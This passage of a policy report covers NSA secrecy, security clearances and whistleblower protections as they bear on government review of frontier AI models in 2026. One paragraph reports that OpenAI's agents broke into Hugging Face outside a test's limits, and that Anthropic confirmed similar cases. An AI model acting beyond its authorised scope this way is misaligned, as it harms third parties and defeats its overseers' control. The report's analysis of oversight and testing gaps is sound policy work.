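The NSA had tried to restrain cryptography research before. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The following summer, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, that presenting cryptography papers at conferences might break arms-export rules. Meyer wrote as a private citizen, and a Senate inquiry later accepted that the NSA had not told him to. Hellman went to the conference anyway and, on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, presented his students' work himself.

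In 1978, the government put secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, one of them from George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Both applicants protested publicly, and officials withdrew the orders within months. That year, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using arms-export rules to stop private scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas would violate the First Amendment.

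Inman, the NSA's director, turned to negotiation. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The NSA objected to few papers, and academic cryptography continued to grow.

The voluntary system had more effect when a company controlled the research. In 1989, Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle describing two new ciphers. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and the company agreed. The paper came out only because a reviewer gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. Xerox had made the decision to comply for Merkle. AI researchers are in a similar position, because their employers own the models and can end a line of work without asking them.

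In the 1970s, the NSA mostly feared that strong ciphers would spread and make spying harder. The 2026 discoveries weaken encryption that people already rely on, which is a better reason to keep the details secret until people can replace it. Academic authors could also ignore an NSA request without much risk, whereas AI developers have seen the Commerce Department take a product off the market with a letter.

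### Whether the secrecy is justified

Some results should stay secret for a time. A published method for breaking a cipher would help criminals and foreign governments before banks and hospitals could switch to a safer cipher. Publishing the benchmarks would let a developer train a model to do well or badly on them. Security researchers often withhold details until people can protect themselves, so the labs' decision not to publish their methods was fairly ordinary.

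The argument from the NSA's expertise is weaker. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. That may be true of code-breaking, but CAISI, the British institute and private companies all tested Fable 5's safeguards. The NSA's skills are a reason to involve it in the tests that need them, but they don't justify stopping CAISI from publishing its other work.

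The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. A right to see discoveries first would let it exploit unpatched flaws before anyone else knew about them. Its role in promoting Dual_EC_DRBG is a reason to take this conflict seriously. However, there is no evidence that the agency has withheld a discovery in this case. According to VandeHei, it issued its December warning sooner than even the companies expected.

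Secrecy might also reduce the United States' lead instead of protecting it. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would continue the research and that nobody could keep "a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If the government classified the work of cryptographers from other countries, some of them might lose access to it.

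The lack of outside checks makes it hard to correct mistakes or rule out bad motives. If the NSA's tests miss a dangerous ability, outside researchers cannot point that out. If the threshold is too low, a harmless model could be held up and its developer might not be able to explain why. Anthropic was suing the government over the Pentagon's designation when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. Nobody has shown that the lawsuit influenced the decision, and the request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. But a published assessment would have made it easier to dismiss the suspicion that the lawsuit played a part. A review can be closed to the public and still have independent auditors, as in the Navy's submarine program, and some proposals for mandatory review of AI models include them.

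The review also concentrates on one kind of danger. The order calls for benchmarks of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", not of whether the model might act against its developer's wishes. The break-in at Hugging Face involved both, since OpenAI's agents could hack a real company and did so outside the limits of a test. Forlini notes that Anthropic later confirmed three similar cases. Two models could score the same on hacking ability even if one was much more likely to attack a system that its users never meant it to touch. The NSA may be testing for this as well, but the order does not require it. A lab with a month left before launch has good reason to work first on the test that could delay its release, so tests for loss of control could get less attention.

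## Security clearances and who may take part in safety decisions

The government's benchmarks for unreleased AI models are classified, so only people with security clearances can examine all the evidence behind a result. Officials decide who gets a clearance, which gives them influence over who at a lab can take part in a safety decision and over the careers of those who do.

### How a person gets a clearance

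A contractor's employee can apply for a clearance only if the employer sponsors the application and shows that the job requires access to classified information. The employee fills in a long questionnaire about relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts and drug use. Investigators, mostly from the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), check records and interview people who know the employee. Officials then weigh the findings under thirteen guidelines on matters such as foreign influence and money problems.

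Even a Top Secret clearance does not entitle its holder to see any particular document. Whoever controls the information must also agree that the holder's work requires it, a condition officials call "need to know". A cleared researcher could therefore be unable to see the NSA's findings about a model they helped build.

An employee signs a nondisclosure agreement, which normally lasts for life, before seeing anything classified. Automated systems continue to check criminal, financial and travel records after the clearance is approved. A rule in the Federal Register (2020) also requires contractors' cleared staff to report foreign travel and foreign contacts. AI researchers often have colleagues and relatives abroad, so they may have a lot to report.

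The wait for a clearance is long by the standards of AI development. *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026), published by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, gives the latest averages for contractors. Its totals for late 2025 leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
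| Decision | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |
| Total in late 2025 | 227 days | 156 days |

If an OpenAI researcher had applied for a Top Secret clearance on the day the company first warned about Astra, the average wait would have lasted until April 2027, seven months after the model's release. Officials can grant an interim clearance sooner, but a lab cannot count on one.

Other official figures look much better. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR*, a government progress report, put the average Top Secret investigation at 57 days, the fastest in over a decade, with 100,696 cases still open. But the 57-day average covers only the investigation, and according to ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026), the council's averages also mix contractors with large numbers of military recruits.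 The contractor figures are therefore a better guide for a lab planning a safety team.

### What a company has to do

A company needs a facility clearance before any of its staff can see classified information. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or an already cleared company must sponsor it, so it cannot apply on its own. The company must also be organized under US law, be free of excessive foreign control, and pose no unacceptable risk to national security in the judgment of the responsible agency.

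The company's senior manager in charge, its security officer, and the official who runs its program for detecting insider threats must always hold clearances. The last two must also be US citizens. The agency decides which other executives and directors need clearances.

This gives the government strong leverage over a company that depends on classified work. If the agency invalidates a facility clearance, the company cannot win new classified contracts and can continue existing ones only if the customer agrees. If the agency revokes the clearance, the company must also give up all its classified material. Anthropic spent 18 months getting its Top Secret facility clearance, so a lab that lost one could be shut out of this work for a long time. In the refusal model, this work is part of X, the business a firm could lose if the government retaliated.

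### Hearings after Greene, and the limits set by Egan

Clearances can give the state an even stronger hold over individuals, because a specialist in classified work may have few other jobs to go to. William Greene was an aeronautical engineer and the general manager of a company that made equipment for the armed forces. In 1953, the Navy withdrew his clearance over alleged ties to Communists, many of them through his former wife. His company had no work for him without a clearance, so he left a job that paid $18,000 a year and ended up as an architectural draftsman on $4,400.

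Greene had hearings, but the officials relied on confidential reports he never saw, from informants he could not question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled in his favor. It held that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorized a system in which people could lose their jobs without a chance to confront their accusers. The court did not decide whether the Constitution forbade such a system.

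President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an executive order that still governs contractors' clearances. It entitles an employee to written reasons, a chance to reply, a hearing with a lawyer, and an opportunity to cross-examine witnesses. The order makes exceptions for some confidential sources, and a department head can skip the procedure if following it would endanger national security.

*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) limited what an employee can do after being denied a security clearance. Thomas Egan was a laborer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of criminal convictions and a drinking problem, then dismissed him because his job required one. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but could not reconsider whether Egan was a security risk.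 The court reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about someone's future behavior, which outsiders are poorly placed to second-guess. The court also stated that nobody has a right to a clearance.

Judges have since applied *Egan* widely, but it does not clearly rule out every constitutional claim. In May 2025, a federal judge ruled that a presidential order against the law firm Perkins Coie was retaliation for the firm's clients and views, and struck it down, including the suspension of staff clearances. The government appealed. In that case, the president acted against a whole firm and gave his reasons openly. An individual researcher who lost a clearance after objecting to a model's release would have a harder case, because officials could cite a foreign relative or an unreported trip as the reason. Whistleblower law also gives such a researcher some protection.

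### Clearances tied to opinion

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisory committee. In 1949, the committee advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953. The charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and his old ties to Communists, most of which officials had known about for years.

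The hearing in spring 1954 put Oppenheimer at a serious disadvantage. His lead lawyer had no clearance, so he could not see the classified documents that the commission's lawyer used to question witnesses. The FBI had also been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. A three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed, four to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to end.

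In their main opinion on Oppenheimer's clearance, the commissioners cited his associations and defects in his character, and denied that they were punishing him for his advice. The decision had some basis, because he had lied to security officers during the war. But the written charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and other scientists could see that unwelcome technical advice might later count against them. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision, saying that the commission had broken its own rules.

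On 9 April 2025, President Trump used the same power against a company's staff. Chris Krebs had run CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, until Trump fired him in November 2020 for saying the presidential election had been secure. By 2025, he was an executive at the security firm SentinelOne. Trump ordered officials to revoke Krebs's clearance and investigate his time in government. The order also suspended the clearances of people at organizations associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne, pending a review.

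SentinelOne replied the next day that it would cooperate. It said that fewer than ten employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week after the order to fight it without involving the company. When Reuters asked dozens of cybersecurity companies and trade groups about the order, almost none would comment.

Nobody accused Krebs's cleared colleagues of doing anything wrong. When employees can lose their clearances because of one colleague, their employer has a reason to part with whoever attracted the president's attention, even if it thinks that person was right. SentinelOne could manage without the clearances because so few of its staff needed them. A lab that had built a classified safety team would have more to lose, and its managers might start to treat an outspoken researcher as a risk to everyone else's access.

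### Who would be left out

With rare exceptions, only US citizens can hold a clearance. A non-citizen with an unusual skill can sometimes get limited access to particular information, but never to anything Top Secret.

Labs do not publish how many of their researchers a clearance requirement would exclude. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reported that all 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were immigrants, and that seven were born in China. IFP's *High-Skilled Immigration* found that 25 of 42 leading American AI startups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had an immigrant founder.

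These figures overstate how many people the citizenship rule would exclude, since many immigrants have become citizens and some people educated abroad are American. But a naturalized citizen with close family in China can still face a long investigation and be denied a clearance. Other researchers may not want to apply because they would have to answer questions about their private lives and accept a lifelong duty of secrecy.

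Foreign staff can also lose access to their own lab's models, as Anthropic's did when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. According to Just Security, officials had earlier discussed barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea from the June executive order after companies objected.

Such rules especially affect safety testers. Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it. A test of whether a model can help design a weapon may produce controlled information, so a lab might have to keep some foreign staff away from the test even if those staff still helped train the model. Just Security expects that labs may need to exclude Chinese nationals from certain weapons-related evaluations, because government policy is to deny them licenses for military technical data.

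### Two safety teams with different evidence

OpenAI has disclosed more than most labs about its plans for staff with security clearances. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) reports that, before the deal, OpenAI wanted cleared researchers who could track how the military used its models and advise the government on risks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) promises cleared engineers to help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". It does not state how many there will be or whether they can stop a use they consider dangerous.

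Unlike Anthropic's staff, those researchers could see for themselves when a model kept making mistakes in classified work. But they could not share the classified details with uncleared colleagues, who might be best able to find the cause in the model's training.

A lab with fewer reviewers might miss more flaws, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a lab has 60 safety researchers, 18 of them with clearances, and each of the 60 has a 10% chance of spotting a certain flaw in a test. If they worked independently, all 60 would miss the flaw 0.2% of the time (0.9 to the power of 60), but the 18 with clearances would miss it 15% of the time. Real reviewers share training and assumptions, so the gap would be smaller. It could also be larger if the one specialist in that kind of flaw were not a citizen.

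Officials can narrow the gap by sharing the useful part of a secret in a form that uncleared staff may see. In 2025, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for dangerous nuclear questions, and Anthropic's technical staff used it to build a filter. This worked because the agency wanted Anthropic to act on the information. A finding that embarrassed an agency, or revealed a weakness it wanted to exploit, would be less likely to reach uncleared staff.

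### Directors who vote without the facts

Clearance rules can also divide a board. Directors without clearances must be formally excluded from classified information, and DCSA's *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2020) includes model resolutions for excluding them. A similar Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Key personnel*, requires the board to name the excluded directors and affirm that they will not have access to any classified information disclosed to the organization.

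Withholding classified information from uncleared directors works well enough when the classified work is a small part of the business, but badly when the secret concerns the safety of the company's main product. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, for instance, must approve a decision that relies heavily on how dangerous rivals' models already are. A cleared executive might know from a classified briefing that those models were much weaker than people thought, but uncleared directors and trustees would have to vote without that information.

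Votes on a release by directors without security clearances would probably still be valid. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. But those officers may want the release, and an uncleared director has no way to check what they leave out.

### What vetting can prevent

Labs have good reason to vet their staff, because an employee who can copy a model's weights can give away years of work in a day. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers while he was secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building. A check on foreign travel and outside business might have caught him.

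Vetting would not stop every theft. Metz and Tan report that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and stole details of its technology. Background checks on employees do little against outsiders, and employees who pass them can still steal. Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance when he copied the NSA's files. Strict vetting can also drive away people a lab needs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Chinese companies and universities now offer the frontier research that once drew Chinese scientists abroad, so those who feel unwelcome in the United States can do that work in China.

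Cleared staff can also receive warnings that the government will not give to anyone else, such as which foreign group is trying to steal a model and how. These warnings are most useful if they reach someone who can change the lab's security quickly.

### Plans to clear more AI researchers

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave several agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships may include threat intelligence and help with vetting employees. The memorandum also ordered work on a reserve of AI experts from outside government that agencies could call on, and it requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that national security staff depend on. If officials apply that requirement to OpenAI's agreement, its cleared researchers might be able to see a dangerous use but not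 block it.

In August, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) supported faster clearances for leading AI researchers, or one-time briefings on a particular secret. A one-time briefing avoids the eight-month wait for a clearance, but the government chooses the subject, so it works better for warning developers about spies than for answering a safety team's questions. The committee's bill would also set up a three-year pilot program for the NSA to share threat information with frontier developers.

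Just Security recommends vetting employees according to how much harm they could do. Most staff would need only basic checks, while the few who could move a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face close scrutiny. Labs could do this without giving anyone a clearance, and foreign researchers could keep most of their access.

California law lets employees request a copy of certain background reports, which makes it hard for a lab to investigate possible foreign influence in secret. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive evidence and send the lab only a recommendation about access. This part of the proposal is more troubling because an engineer could lose a job over evidence that neither the engineer nor the employer had seen, much as Greene did. Eisenhower's hearing rules cover access to classified information, so they might not apply to someone who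 had lost access only to a company's own model.

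## What happens to employees who object

An employee who raises a safety problem at a firm that depends on the state may face resistance from both the employer and the agency that pays it, since both may want the work finished on time. The employer controls the employee's job, and the agency often controls their security clearance.

### The route an objection takes

An employee usually takes an objection to a manager first. If the manager rejects it, the employee can go to the customer agency and then to its inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct with some independence from the agency's leaders. Congress and the press usually come last. Each step takes the objection further from the people whose budget or schedule it threatens.

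Classification can block all of these steps. A manager who isn't cleared for a project cannot lawfully hear what is wrong with it. The customer agency can, but it may have asked for what the employee objects to. An inspector general can usually see the evidence but cannot order the agency to fix the problem. Members of Congress don't need clearances, but their staff do, and agencies share details of the most sensitive programs with only a few committees. Giving classified documents to a reporter can be a crime even if they reveal wrongdoing. Mark Klein, who had no clearance, did not face that danger when he passed on AT&T's wiring documents.

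A 1998 law gives intelligence employees, including contractors' staff, a separate route to Congress. An employee takes an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. The law excludes differences of opinion about public policy. An engineer might be able to use it to report that officials were hiding a model's serious failures, but probably not to argue that a legal surveillance program went too far.

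### Ernest Fitzgerald and the C-5A

A. Ernest Fitzgerald was a civilian cost analyst for the Air Force. At a hearing on 13 November 1968, Senator William Proxmire asked him whether the C-5A, a transport plane that Lockheed was building, would cost $2 billion more than planned. POGO, a watchdog group that Fitzgerald helped inspire, recounts in *A Tribute to Pentagon Whistleblower Ernie Fitzgerald* that he began with the Pentagon's approved answer, then told Proxmire that the figure "could be approximately right."

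The Supreme Court's *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982) describes how Fitzgerald's superiors responded. Within two months, staff had written a memo for the outgoing Air Force secretary listing three ways to remove him. One was a reduction in force, which abolishes a job to save money. The next administration used that method, and Fitzgerald lost his job on 5 January 1970.

About 60 members of Congress protested. President Nixon had asked his chief of staff to find Fitzgerald another job, but budget officials resisted, partly because they thought Fitzgerald spoke too freely to friends in Congress. White House aide Alexander Butterfield called him a top cost expert with very low marks for loyalty, and recommended to "let him bleed, for a while at least."

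Fitzgerald appealed to the Civil Service Commission, which enforced the rules on federal employment. Those rules didn't normally protect his type of job, and they covered him only because he was a veteran. The commission began a closed hearing in 1971, and he had to sue to get a public one. In September 1973, the commission's examiner found that the Air Force had abolished the job for reasons personal to Fitzgerald, not to save money, and recommended reinstating him. But the examiner rejected his claim that the Air Force had punished him for his testimony.

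A White House recording makes that last finding harder to accept. In January 1973, Nixon told an aide that the problem was not Fitzgerald's complaint about the overruns, "but that he was doing it in public." The tape isn't conclusive, because after the aide corrected some details, Nixon decided he had been thinking of another case.

Fitzgerald received $80,000 in back pay, but the Air Force gave him what he considered minor work, so he sued again. He got his old position back in June 1982, more than 12 years after losing it. That same week, the Supreme Court ruled that nobody can sue a president for damages over official acts. Nixon had already paid Fitzgerald $142,000 under an agreement that required only another $28,000 if Nixon lost the case.

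He stayed at the Pentagon until 2006 and testified at more than 50 hearings. Other employees brought him evidence of overpricing, such as a 34-cent cap for a stool leg that had cost the Air Force $916.55. GovInfo's *Fitzgerald, A. Ernest* lists the 1987 hearing where he testified about the secrecy agreements that employees with security clearances had to sign. Congress then barred spending that year on any such agreement that obstructed employees' communication with Congress, a rule set out in a Department of Justice brief (1988).

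Fitzgerald had unusual advantages. His evidence was about money and mostly not secret, and Senator Proxmire's committee hired him as a consultant after the Air Force let him go. Even with a ruling in his favor, he spent most of his forties and early fifties fighting for a job he was entitled to.

### Walter Tamosaitis at Hanford

The Energy Department hired Bechtel to build a plant at Hanford, the former plutonium site, that would turn more than 50 million gallons of radioactive waste into glass. Walter Tamosaitis was an engineer at Bechtel's main subcontractor, URS, so Bechtel stood between his employer and the government. He led a study of 28 technical problems, and by October 2009 the only one left was how to keep the waste properly mixed. In a badly mixed tank, hydrogen could build up and explode, or plutonium could clump together and start a chain reaction.

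Tamosaitis wanted until September 2010 to solve the problem. Bechtel wanted to finish by June, and missing that date would have put a $6 million fee at risk, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Tamosaitis v. URS, Inc* (2014). Bechtel declared the problem solved. Tamosaitis took a list of 50 concerns to a project meeting on 1 July and emailed consultants who might support him.

The emails that followed show how a customer can get a contractor's employee removed without formally ordering it. Someone at the Energy Department complained about Tamosaitis's messages and invited Bechtel to use the complaint "to accelerate staffing changes." Bechtel's project director forwarded it to URS, writing, "Walt is killing us." A URS manager replied that Tamosaitis would be gone the next day. On 2 July, URS took his badge and phone and sent him off the site. He went from supervising a $500 million program to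 working in a basement office with no staff.

Two weeks later Tamosaitis wrote to the independent Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which interviewed 45 witnesses. The board's report, *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011), blamed both the department and its contractors for discouraging technical dissent, especially when it threatened the schedule or budget. People on the project already knew about the problems he raised. But his colleagues learned from his removal, and were constantly reminded by the basement office, that managers would deal harshly with people who questioned them.

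The board found that other warnings had stalled too. A 2009 study found that radioactive particles at Hanford would settle out of the air at 0.1 to 0.3 centimeters per second. The department's safety calculations assumed a rate of 1.0, which made an accident look less dangerous to people downwind because more of the material would settle before reaching them. Senior department officials testified that they never received the study. When an expert witness declined to defend the department's figure at a public hearing, its managers rebuked the witness afterwards.

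The department's own review reported that most staff did not share these fears, but managers had escorted employees to their interviews. The board did not decide whether URS had retaliated against Tamosaitis, so it could confirm in its report that the project had a problem without getting him his job back.

His warnings led the department to order a full-scale test of the mixing system, and by 2013 it had halted construction of two major facilities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hanford nuclear weapons site whistle-blower wins $4.1-million settlement* (2015). URS dismissed him that year. In 2014, the Ninth Circuit appeals court revived his lawsuit, holding that a company that punishes an employee to satisfy a customer is liable if it knows the customer wants to retaliate. The suit could not proceed against the Energy Department because he had added it to his original complaint too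 late. AECOM, which had bought URS, settled in August 2015 for $4.1 million and denied any retaliation.

### Who paid for the dispute

Taxpayers covered much of the cost of fighting Tamosaitis. By mid-2014, the department had reimbursed URS $3 million and Bechtel $500,000 for legal fees in disputes with him and another objector, Donna Busche, according to the Associated Press' *Senator questions Hanford legal fees*. The department said such payments were lawful. It generally cannot pay a contractor's legal costs if the contractor loses, which gives contractors a reason to settle before a ruling.

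It is unclear whether the department also covered the $4.1 million. It reimbursed settlements in other cases with little scrutiny. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit of the Department of Energy's Management of Contractor Fines, Penalties* (2016) found three whistleblower settlements, costing over $1.8 million, for which officials had no record of the required review. Like an indemnity for accidents, reimbursement protects a company from the cost of retaliating.

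Busche's case shows how little an inspector general may be able to do. She was head of nuclear safety for URS at the plant until the company fired her in February 2014. At the request of the energy secretary's office, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reviewed the firing in *Issues Pertaining to the Termination of Ms. Donna Busche* (2014). The case involved no classified information, but the inspector general could not reach a conclusion because the contractors withheld thousands of documents as legally privileged. Bechtel (2014) replied that it had offered a way to share them without losing that protection, and that the inspector general had declined.

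Tamosaitis and Busche had more success with a claim about money. With Gary Brunson, a former federal engineering chief at Hanford, they accused Bechtel and URS of charging the government for substandard work. The government took up part of the case, and the companies agreed to pay $125 million in November 2016 while denying wrongdoing. The Department of Justice's *BNI and URS to Pay $125 Million Resolving Alleged False Claims* also describes an allegation that Bechtel used public money to lobby members of Congress and play down the concerns of the safety board, which was itself publicly funded.

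### GAO's review of Energy Department contractors

Similar problems occurred beyond Hanford. GAO's *Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (2016) examined how the Energy Department handled objections at its largest sites, including 87 retaliation complaints from 2009 to 2014. The department ran an office where contractors' employees could raise concerns outside their own company, but officials often sent those concerns back to the contractor. At one site they transferred 14% and referred another 26%, and the rules did not require them to ask the employee first. Contractors also ran their own offices. At one, a manager confirmed an employee's report of safety violations, and the company's top lawyer then pressed the manager to change her conclusion.

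The complaint process favored companies. In a sample of 30 complaints, 22 employees appeared to have no lawyer, while lawyers wrote 26 of the company responses. Employees who won could not enforce the result. In one earlier case, the department ordered $300,000 in compensation, but a court held that the department had no duty to make the contractor pay.

The department itself rarely punished retaliation. The review's summary, GAO's *Department of Energy* (2016), reports that it issued two violation notices in 20 years. The summary also explains why officials may have underestimated the problem. Many contractors surveyed their own staff, and in some surveys only about 5% replied, partly because employees doubted their answers would stay anonymous.

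Some of this has improved. Since January 2017, the department's rules have made clear that it can fine a contractor for retaliating over a nuclear safety concern. It revised its rules for handling concerns in 2019, and the safety board closed its Hanford recommendation that July, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019). But GAO also recommended independent checks on whether employees feel free to speak, and it still lists that recommendation as only partly carried out.

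### What federal law protects

Two similar laws now protect most contractors' employees. 10 U.S.C. § 4701 covers Pentagon and NASA contractors, and 41 U.S.C. § 4712 covers most others. Section 4712 began as a temporary program that GAO thought might fix some of the Energy Department's problems, and Congress made it permanent in December 2016. Both laws protect an employee who reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, a violation of law related to a contract, or gross mismanagement or waste. The employee can report to Congress, an inspector general, GAO, the officials overseeing the contract, or a company manager responsible for investigating misconduct. Neither law protects a disclosure to the press.

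An employee has three years to complain to the inspector general, who investigates before the agency's head decides. If the agency denies relief or takes more than 210 days, the employee can sue the company and ask for a jury. Both laws also forbid a company to retaliate at an official's request, unless the request is a binding order within the official's authority. The emails about Tamosaitis would probably not count as one. A decision to revoke an employee's clearance might, so a company that then removed the employee from classified work would have a better defense.

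Neither law covers intelligence contractors' staff if they report on an intelligence agency's activities or on something they discovered while working for one. This gap matters for AI because the NSA and the public may use the same underlying model. A researcher who found a dangerous flaw in that model while helping the NSA could fall outside both laws, while a colleague who found the same flaw in the commercial version might be protected.

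| Law | Who has protection | Can they take a retaliation claim to court? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 4701 | Staff of Pentagon and NASA contractors, except in intelligence work | Yes |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4712 | Staff of most other federal contractors, except in intelligence work | Yes |
| 50 U.S.C. § 3234 | Staff of intelligence agencies and their contractors | No |
| 50 U.S.C. § 3341(j) | Employees who lose a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure | No |

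The last two laws rely on the executive branch to police itself. An employee who loses a clearance can appeal within the agency and then ask a panel of inspectors general to review the decision. The panel can recommend restoring the clearance, but the agency decides. Because of *Egan*, judges are unlikely to intervene. POGO (2023) and five other groups urged Congress to reform what they called the government's abuse of clearance decisions.

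### Protests over military use

Employees at AI companies have objected to military uses of their work more openly than these engineers could. In 2017, Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter telling their chief executive that the company "should not be in the business of war," and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

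The protest succeeded partly because the contract was tiny compared with Google's advertising business, while the engineers who threatened to leave were hard to replace. In the refusal model, V was small and the downside of complying was unusually visible. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

Employees had less influence in 2026. As the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic approached in February, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their companies to back Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon anyway. It added wording against domestic surveillance a few days later, after customers and staff criticized the deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in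 March, arguing that the company had rushed the deal before settling its safeguards. More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees also personally supported Anthropic in court.

These employees could base their objections on news reports because they were arguing about what the military should do with AI. A company can fully understand such an objection and still disagree. Protests of this kind are not always evidence that a model is unsafe, although an objection to a military use can also concern the model's safety, as in Amodei's argument that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

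### Objections about safety

Someone who believes a lab has misjudged a model's dangers usually needs evidence from inside the company, such as test results or a record of who overruled whom. Confidentiality agreements can therefore hinder such dissent even when nothing is classified. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the press reported it. In June 2024, current and former staff of several labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies to allow public criticism and to set up anonymous channels to their boards, regulators and independent experts.

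By 2026, far more employees were willing to speak out. In the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted government help with a problem no single lab could solve, so signing did not necessarily put them at odds with their employers. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman backed the call.

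Two departing employees were more critical of particular companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that public attention to AI risk then surged. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's job makes his criticism worth taking seriously, but outsiders can't easily check a general claim about a company's culture. No public body has tested his account against sworn testimony and internal documents, as the Hanford board was able to do with Tamosaitis's.

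### What California and a federal bill cover

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has protected some of these employees since January 2026. It covers staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at a frontier developer. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An example of such a risk is a model that could contribute to more than 50 deaths by helping someone make a biological weapon. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on their response.

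An engineer outside the safety teams has no protection under these provisions, although a broader California law covers any employee who reports illegal conduct to the authorities. The act also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the catastrophic-risk provision might not protect an employee who warned that a lawful military use of a model could kill many civilians. A lab that accepted an "any lawful use" term would permit such uses, and could then face internal objections that the act does not protect.

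The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. Grassley had been one of Fitzgerald's allies in Congress. The bill would cover AI companies' employees and contractors whatever their role, and would protect reports about dangers to public safety or national security even if no law had been broken. Employees could complain to the Labor Department and later sue, and employment contracts could not waive these rights. The bill would help someone in Robinson's former position more than someone whose evidence was classified, because the right to sue would not include permission to reveal classified information.

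### Staying inside or leaving

Some safety researchers think they can do more good by keeping their jobs. They see problems early, understand the evidence, and may persuade a colleague who would ignore an outside critic. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, points out that the people who care most about an organization's quality are often the first to leave, which removes its most useful critics. Employees can sometimes speak publicly without leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%.

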